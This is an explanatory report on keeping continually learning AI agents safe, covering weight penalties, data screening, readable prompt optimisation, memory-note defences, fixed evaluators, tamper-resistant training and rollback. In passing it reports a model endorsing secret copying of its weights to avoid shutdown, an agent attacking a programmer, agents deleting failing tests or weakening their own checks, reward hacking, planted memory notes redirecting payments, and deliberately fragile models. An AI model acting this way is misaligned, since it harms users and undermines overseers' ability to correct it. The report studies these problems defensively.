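The penalty has had good results in small trials. In *Objective Matters* (2026), researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, on school mathematics and then tested it for narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathy. With a KL penalty, these traits barely changed however long the training lasted. But small and medium amounts of training without the penalty also had little clear effect, so there was little drift to prevent. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) reports a more demanding trial, in which ordinary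 fine-tuning did change alignment. In two families of models, stronger penalties generally reduced the change. The main drawback is that the penalty limits good changes as well as bad ones. Training also takes more computing, because the release checkpoint must score the same answers.

A KL penalty averages over the requests in the training data, so a large change in behaviour on rare requests can add almost nothing to it. Suppose one request in 10,000 is dangerous, and the model goes from complying with 1% of these to complying with 99%. This adds about 0.00045 to the average divergence. Raising the frequency of a harmless wording from 50% to 52% in every conversation adds 0.0008, nearly twice as much.

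Xia, Tong and colleagues, in *Adversarial Latent Embedding Repair for LLM Continual Learning*, report that even narrow training can cause severe forgetting on a minority of inputs. Their method searches for artificial inputs on which the updated model differs most from a frozen copy, to find where it needs repair. The method doesn't need the original training data, but it can only protect against differences that the search finds.

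### Protecting or freezing weights

Elastic weight consolidation, which DeepMind researchers introduced in 2017, penalises changes to the weights instead of changes to the answers. Training minimises

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ\*)²,

where L_new is the loss on the new material, θᵢ\* is the value of weight i in the release checkpoint, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and Fᵢ estimates how much the old tasks depend on that weight.

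For example, suppose the loss on a new task is lowest when two weights each rise by 1, and each weight adds half the square of its shortfall to that loss. Let λ be 1, and let F be 100 for the first weight, which matters more to the old tasks, and 1 for the second. The first weight then rises by only 1/101, or about 0.01, while the second rises by 0.5.

The method stores two extra numbers for every weight, or 16 billion for a model with 8 billion weights. In *Beyond Static Models*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) still rate such penalties as needing little storage compared with replay, which has to keep old data, and neither method slows the finished model. The weak point is the estimate of F, which comes from a sample of old tasks. If the sample contains no dangerous requests, the weights that produce refusals may look unimportant, and training can then change them freely.

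A developer can also let learning change only a small adapter and freeze the rest of the model, much as a songbird's song becomes fixed after its sensitive period. A typical weight matrix W₀ might be 4,096 × 4,096, with about 16.8 million weights. A low-rank adapter replaces it with W₀ + BA, where B is 4,096 × 16 and A is 16 × 4,096. Training changes only the 131,072 numbers in B and A, less than 1% of the number in W₀, and removing the adapter restores the release checkpoint exactly.

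*In-Cell Learning* (2026) proposes a stricter limit for models stored in 4-bit form, in which each weight takes one of 16 codes. If neighbouring codes stand for values 0.1 apart, every value between 0.25 and 0.35 rounds to 0.3, so learning can move the weight within that range without changing the stored file. The paper argues that the main drawback of updating a deployed model is losing its certification, since every test report and safety review refers to one particular file. Keeping the file the same preserves that reference, but if the model has learned anything, its behaviour has changed, and the old reports don't describe the change.

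### Why small changes in weights can matter

None of these limits on weights guarantees that behaviour will stay nearly the same. Suppose an agent always picks the most likely opening for its answer, and at release it has a 51% probability of refusing a certain kind of request and a 49% probability of agreeing. A tiny change in the weights that shifts two percentage points from refusing to agreeing would make it agree to every such request. Many other weights could change a great deal without altering any answer.

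Developers can't assume that the smallest adapter is the safest, because the evidence is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Gulati and Raval in which misalignment grew steadily with adapter size. But *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes the opposite pattern in an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt. Training a small adapter on insecure code activated a misaligned character in a model with 32 billion weights, but training all the weights on the same code did not. One possible reason is that a small adapter has room only for simple, general changes, such as switching to a character the model already knows.

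Drake and Eberstadt also tried limiting the direction of learning. While training a smaller model on bad medical advice, they pushed its internal activity away from the pattern associated with the misaligned character. This raised broad misalignment from about 24% to about 51%, whereas a push of the same size in a random direction lowered it. Perhaps training compensated for the push by strengthening that pattern. They ran each version only once, but the result suggests that such a safeguard should be tested before anyone relies on it.

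*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that a limit on distance can at most cap how much goes wrong. The outcome depends on which behaviours lie within that distance and whether training finds them.

### Screening what the agent learns from

A developer can also check each exchange before the agent learns from it and reject the harmful ones. Codex offers a simple version of this by letting users stop it from forming memories of conversations that used outside material. After release, the developer has to screen data as they arrive, often one exchange at a time, unlike when filtering pretraining data.

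Most of what a screen rejects may be harmless. Suppose a company collects a million exchanges a day, of which 1,000 would teach the model something bad. A screen that catches 95% of these and wrongly rejects 1% of the rest discards 950 bad exchanges and 9,990 good ones, and lets 50 bad ones through. Qi and colleagues removed most of a model's refusals with ten examples. Those ten were the entire training set, though, and 50 among a million might have much less effect.

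Screening exchanges out of training can also change the model's incentives. Cursor's coding model, for example, learned to make invalid tool calls because the company discarded them instead of scoring them. A company that removes bad exchanges from training should check whether the model has started producing more of them. If it has, the company could keep those exchanges and give them a low reward.

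Some training data look harmless but have bad effects. In *Learning new facts can change LLM behaviour*, a researcher trained a new belief into a model. When a tester then brought up the welfare of AI models, the model called itself a "moral person" and endorsed secretly copying its weights to avoid shutdown. In conversations that touched on the subject less directly, it mostly behaved like the original model. A screen for harmful instructions would probably pass a plain statement of fact, and a brief test might also miss the change in the model. In October 2026, Anthropic researchers showed that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned. Clarke and colleagues found in experiments with old bird names that judging each batch of data separately can miss the effect of combining batches.

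A developer can change how training data are presented instead of rejecting them. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, insecure code that made a model broadly misaligned had little effect when the examples presented it as educational. This approach could let developers keep useful material, such as examples of security flaws. *Objective Matters* tested a related method, in which the training prompts ask for the unwanted behaviour. The models became more robust to attacks, but their personalities drifted about as much as with ordinary fine-tuning.

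### Keeping what the agent learns readable

If an agent learns by writing text, its developer can screen the text it saved as well as its inputs. The refund assistant's conversations were all innocent, but a reviewer might have flagged its note "Refunds end complaints." *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* gives this extra check as one reason to prefer learning through text.

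Biddulph and Carroll proposed a way to apply the same idea to training in *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* (2026). Prompt optimisation improves a model's instructions instead of its weights. They used an optimiser called GEPA, which works in a loop:

1. A model attempts many tasks with its current instructions.
2. A reward function scores the attempts.
3. A second model reads the attempts and scores, and writes better instructions.
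4. The software keeps the instructions that score best and repeats the process.

The researchers tested this on three tasks with deliberately flawed rewards. In one, simulated users described strange beliefs, such as that they were being tracked through their tiles. The reward favoured agreeing with users who had trusted AI advice before and correcting those who had been sceptical. The optimised instructions stated this policy explicitly, including how to tell the two kinds of user apart. Models that learned the same task through weight updates rarely mentioned the distinction in their written reasoning.

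Another model then deleted the harmful instructions and kept the rest, such as advice to suggest professional help. Scores on the flawed reward generally fell, while scores on what the researchers wanted rose.

The method has three known weaknesses. First, on two of the tasks, no set of instructions earned as much reward as weight updates. Second, the method doesn't expose a bad habit that the model already has, because the optimiser doesn't need to write it down. Third, instructions that look harmless can sustain bad behaviour after the policy behind it is removed. When the policy of agreeing with trusting users was gone, leftover advice to use words such as "quantum" and "surveillance" still encouraged the model to confirm their beliefs. A developer therefore has to test the edited instructions as well as read them.

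When an agent's learning is stored as readable text, people can also see what it forgets. *Training-Free Continual Learning for Multimodal Forecasting via Prompt Evolution* (2026) describes a system that learns written guidance for making forecasts. After each period, the system may revise the guidance up to four times, but it adopts a revision only if the revision does better on data held back for testing. Any forgotten rule appears as a deleted line in a comparison of versions. In the one cycle the researchers ran, guidance written for 2024 still worked for commodities and currencies in 2025 and 2026 but failed for search trends. The revision fixed the search forecasts and slightly worsened the others, so the researchers used it only for search trends. A coding assistant could similarly apply a lesson from one project only to that project.

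### Checking notes as the agent uses them

Once an agent has thousands of notes, people can't review all of them every time a review is needed. *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that estimates which of the notes an agent has just retrieved will make it act wrongly. In the paper's example, an agent booking a flight retrieves five notes. One looks suspicious but has no effect, while another looks routine but makes the agent send the payment details to a thief.

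To find out which notes cause harm, the researchers pause an agent just before it acts, rewrite one note to remove any harmful instruction, and run the rest of the task with both the original and the rewritten note. They record whether the rewrite changed the next action, stopped an attack, prevented a rule violation or turned a failed task into a successful one. They run each comparison three times and use the majority result. This would be far too slow for daily use, so they train a model with 7 billion weights to predict the results from the information available to the agent before it acts. When a prediction passes a threshold, a larger model rewrites the note.

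The table shows results on the benchmark where the improvements were largest. An attack succeeds when a planted note makes the agent do what the attacker wants.

| Planted note | Attacks that succeeded, no defence | With DriftGuard | Tasks completed, no defence | With DriftGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An open instruction to do something else | 46.7% | 5.3% | 47.7% | 77.3% |
| A forged record of past experience | 48.3% | 4.2% | 38.3% | 75.1% |
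| An instruction that waits for a certain topic | 77.4% | 3.3% | 11.5% | 56.1% |

On a second benchmark, attacks succeeded about 22% of the time without a defence and 6% with DriftGuard. DriftGuard added 1.5 seconds to each task, mostly for rewriting, while the fastest alternative added 6.2 seconds.

Detection is harder than these results suggest, because harmful notes are rare. On the hardest test, about 4% of retrieved notes caused harm. When set to flag 10% of harmless notes, DriftGuard found 55% of the harmful ones. Out of 1,000 retrieved notes, it would flag about 23 harmful ones and 96 harmless ones. Carefully rewriting a harmless note may do little damage, but rewriting nearly every note made the agents fail most of their tasks.

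Pan and colleagues changed one note at a time, so their method, like Huang and Ma's, can miss harm that several notes cause together. They also tested deliberate attacks rather than honest mistakes. DriftGuard might flag the refund assistant's note, because rewriting it could change what the assistant does next, but that change alone wouldn't show whether the refund was a mistake.

### Whether text is enough

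Steven Byrnes objects that open-ended learning can't happen through text alone. He argues that if a model knew only the science of several centuries ago, putting books on everything discovered since in its context window would not let it reason in whole new fields the way someone who had learned them could. If he is right, an agent that makes major discoveries will need to change its weights, and readable notes will hold only part of what it has learned.

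A common argument for limiting updates is that most jobs don't require unbounded ones. A coding assistant, for example, has to learn a firm's date format, build commands and past mistakes, all of which fit in files. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests that bounded, readable updates are plausibly enough for most work, but that unbounded weight updates might be necessary for problems such as curing cancer. It also warns that if open agents with unbounded updates became much more capable, companies with safer designs might feel pressure to follow.

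Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, suggest a more practical division between what an agent stores outside its weights and what it learns by updating them. A deployed assistant should remember a user's preferences, follow a changed policy and keep the abilities its developer tested. It can store the preferences in notes and the policy in a searchable document, without changing its weights. This doesn't answer Byrnes's objection, but it would reserve weight updates for lessons that need them.

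### An evaluator the agent cannot edit

Simulated agents with an inherited evaluator could replace old habits while keeping a fixed standard for what to learn. A developer can do something similar for an AI agent by storing its reward function or written principles where later learning cannot change them. By contrast, MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked a programmer who had rejected its code, could edit the file that described its values.

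Someone or something has to apply written principles. If the learning agent judges its own work, its interpretation of a word such as "honest" could drift while the document stays the same. A frozen copy of the release checkpoint could judge instead, though it would not understand work far beyond its own ability. People may still need to revise the principles. Anthropic's constitution for Claude says that if the model comes to disagree with it after real reflection, Anthropic wants to know. An agent can report such a disagreement without having the power to change the document.

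*Artificial Id* (Shkolnikov, 2026) uses a simulation to show how a fixed standard can be exploited without any reasoning. Very simple controllers took turns steering a body around a virtual dish. A controller's remaining life ran down 20 times more slowly near food, and when one died, a slightly altered copy of a survivor replaced it. The controllers evolved a constant backward push that kept the body from turning and left it resting just inside the feeding area, rather than the sensor-based steering the designer expected. A hand-built controller that used the food sensors did better, so the easy trick that evolved was not the best solution even by the simulation's own standard.

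An agent that tries many approaches is likely to find a flaw even in a good evaluator. If the evaluator overrates just 1% of possible approaches, an agent that tries 300 at random has a 95% chance of hitting at least one of them. If it keeps whatever scores best, the flaw can then shape everything it learns next. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* recommends keeping separate evidence of quality that the agent is not trained on, and deciding in advance what to do when that evidence disagrees with the evaluator's scores. For the refund assistant, this could mean having an accountant check a sample of refunds and stopping the learning if too many are unjustified.

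Abbas and colleagues treat the worst harms as limits rather than costs. If a reward function puts a price on leaking medical records, a large enough benefit will make a leak worthwhile. They instead require

pₖ ≤ εₖ,

where pₖ is the probability of severe harm k on each request and εₖ is the highest probability the developer will accept. No benefit can then make up for breaking the limit. But the limit is only as good as the estimate of pₖ, which is hard to measure for rare harms.

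The agent must also be unable to change the tests. *Agentic Evolution is the Path to Evolving LLMs* (Lin, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that proposes an update to itself, tests it, and then commits or rejects it. The system can also edit the tests. This lets it add a test after a new kind of failure, but it could also weaken a test that a bad update would fail. One solution is to let the agent add tests freely but require a person's approval to change or delete one.

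Keeping an evaluator fixed risks keeping a mistaken one. Freezing learned skills can also cause failures. When the left and right food sensors were swapped in Shkolnikov's simulation, a frozen controller steered away from the food, while a population that kept adapting learned the new arrangement. The survival rule stayed the same in both cases. This suggests keeping the standard fixed and letting the skills change, provided the standard is right. Shkolnikov also proposes, but has not tested, a boundary that prevents adaptation from changing an agent's permissions, trusted information and firm rules.

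### Training for what comes after

A developer can train a model so that its good behaviour survives later learning, an approach known as tamper-resistant training. An outer loop repeatedly simulates what might happen after release. It copies the model, fine-tunes the copy on new data, measures how harmful the copy has become, and adjusts the original to reduce that harm. In symbols, training minimises

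L(θ) + μ 𝔼[H(θₖ)],

where L(θ) is the loss on the model's present tasks, θₖ is the weights after k steps of simulated later training, H measures how harmful that later model is, and μ sets how much this matters. The average covers different kinds of later training.

Tamper-resistant training is the closest engineering parallel to natural selection on learners. Evolution favoured animals that kept surviving as they learned, however they behaved at birth. Likewise, the outer loop optimises the model for how it behaves after further learning. MAML has the same structure, but its purpose is to make models learn new tasks quickly rather than to prevent some kinds of learning.

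Suppose a developer has two candidate models. Model A complies with 1% of harmful requests at release and 30% after a simulated month of work. Model B complies with 2% at release and 5% after the same month. The developer would choose A if they tested the models only at release, but B if they also tested them after the simulated month. Even a developer who lacks the resources to run the full training loop can compare candidates this way.

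*Hair-Trigger Alignment* (2026) shows that the ordinary test can be misleading, because two models can give the same answers at release and react very differently to the same later training. Researchers used a similar loop for the opposite purpose, to build models that passed safety tests but became unsafe after a small update on harmless data. For a Llama model with 3 billion weights, safety stayed well below its starting level over various numbers of updates. It also fell when the update used different harmless examples from those used to create the weakness. The researchers built this fragility on purpose, so the experiment doesn't show how often it arises by accident.

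Trials of protective methods are less encouraging. O'Brien and colleagues reported that several hundred steps of fine-tuning could undo the defences available in 2025. The outer loop can prepare a model only for the kinds of later training that the developer thought to simulate. If every real update requires simulating 100 later ones, training also takes roughly 100 times as much computing unless the developer finds a shortcut.

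If tamper-resistant training makes a model resist harmful updates, the model may also resist corrections from its developer, because a weight update doesn't show who made it or why. If the protected behaviour turned out to be wrong, the developer might have to go back to a version from before that training.

### Repeating character training

If training cannot make good behaviour permanent, a developer can restore it with further training. *A list of research directions in character training* describes one way to do this. A stronger model produces answers with a written constitution in its context, and the model in training learns to prefer those answers to its own. The model then trains on its own reflections about the constitution and on conversations in which two copies of it discuss the constitution for ten turns.

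The daily repetition proposed in *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* is based on the schedule of the Cursor system that Jackson and colleagues describe, but that system includes no character training.

Training a model every night to restore its intended character might limit how far it drifts. Suppose each day's work moves the model 1 unit away from that character, always in the same direction. Without correction, it is 180 units away after 180 days. If each night's training halves the accumulated distance, the distance settles at 2 units at the end of each working day and 1 unit after training. Fehér and colleagues used the same kind of contracting rule for zebra finch song. The method works only if the nightly training can correct every kind of change, including ones nobody has noticed.

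That is a strong assumption, because safety training can make a model behave well on ordinary prompts while a bad habit survives in the situation where it arose. Character training can also have side effects on traits that the constitution doesn't mention, and these might build up if the developer repeats the training every night. A trial would have to measure those traits and test the model on the customers' kinds of work.

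Agents that learn through context may need a reminder rather than training. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models from ten organisations in long coding sessions. Some models gradually lost the tone and self-description of an assistant, and summarising the conversation did not reliably restore them. A single reminder of the intended role largely restored the tone. But in tests of whether models followed formatting instructions, the reminder helped no more than a similar text that didn't mention the role, so restoring a model's tone may not restore its behaviour.

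### Rollback and retesting

Rollback means returning an agent to an earlier version. It's simple if the developer has kept everything that shaped the agent, including its weights, notes, tools and instructions. Lin and colleagues' design logs every proposed change and where it came from, so people can trace a fault and reverse it. Rollback can't undo the agent's past actions or take back text it has spread, as OpenAI found with users who had saved their chatbot's persona.

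Restoring an earlier version also discards whatever the agent has learned since. If the firm discovers in December that its assistant began deleting failing tests in September, restoring the August notes loses three months of useful lessons. Staff could copy the good notes back one by one. If the lessons were stored in the model's weights instead, staff would have to retrain the August version on the later data, leaving out the examples they suspect.

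A developer could avoid most accumulated drift by training every new version from the release checkpoint on all the data approved so far. In experiments where models learned to prefer their own answers, their traits grew stronger when each round continued from the last, but not when each round started from the original model. However, restarting means processing more data with each update. After 180 daily updates, the developer would have processed 16,290 days' worth of data instead of 180, about 90 times as much.

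Rollback works only if someone notices the problem. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) recommends that developers who retrain a whole model compare it with a frozen baseline before redeployment and keep the old checkpoint. It warns that this does not work for a model that never stops changing, since there is no stable version to test. An agent can instead save its lessons for the developer to apply in batches. If the developer applies them once a week, each test covers a fixed version, but a user's correction may take a week to have any effect.

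A developer can use a small daily test to decide when to run a full one. Suppose an agent normally refuses 99% of harmful requests, and its developer tries 200 every day on a copy that cannot learn from them. If the developer runs a full test whenever the copy fails to refuse six or more, an agent that still refuses 99% will cause a false alarm about once every two months. If the agent's refusal rate falls to 95%, the daily test has a 94% chance of catching the change on the first day. It could still miss a fall that affects only the kind of request one customer makes.

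Other useful triggers for a retest include a new tool, a new model working from old notes, an unusual number of edits to memory, or a monitor's forecast that behaviour is about to change. Lawfare points out that later training could give a model new abilities, such as carrying out a cyberattack, or bring back tendencies that its developer had removed. Retests therefore have to cover both the agent's abilities and its tendencies.

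Most of these methods work for only some of the ways in which an agent learns.

| Method | Context | Persistent memory | Weight updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance penalties, small adapters and frozen weights | No effect | No effect | Limit how far training moves the model, but can miss large changes in rare situations |
| Screening | Can block harmful text before the agent reads it | Can check each note before the agent saves it | Can reject training examples, but may miss those that do harm together |
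| Readable learning | People can read the text while it lasts | People can read, correct and delete notes | Works only where written instructions replace the update |
| DriftGuard | Covers only text that comes from notes | Rewrites risky notes when the agent retrieves them | No effect |
| Fixed evaluator | Can judge answers during a session | Can decide which lessons the agent keeps | Scores all later training, including any flaw the agent finds |
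| Tamper-resistant training | Not designed for it | Not designed for it | Prepares the model for the kinds of update that the developer simulates |
| Repeated character training | A reminder can restore the tone | Leaves the notes as they are | Might correct drift between updates, though nobody has tested it daily |
| Rollback | Start a new session | Restore earlier notes | Restore earlier weights |
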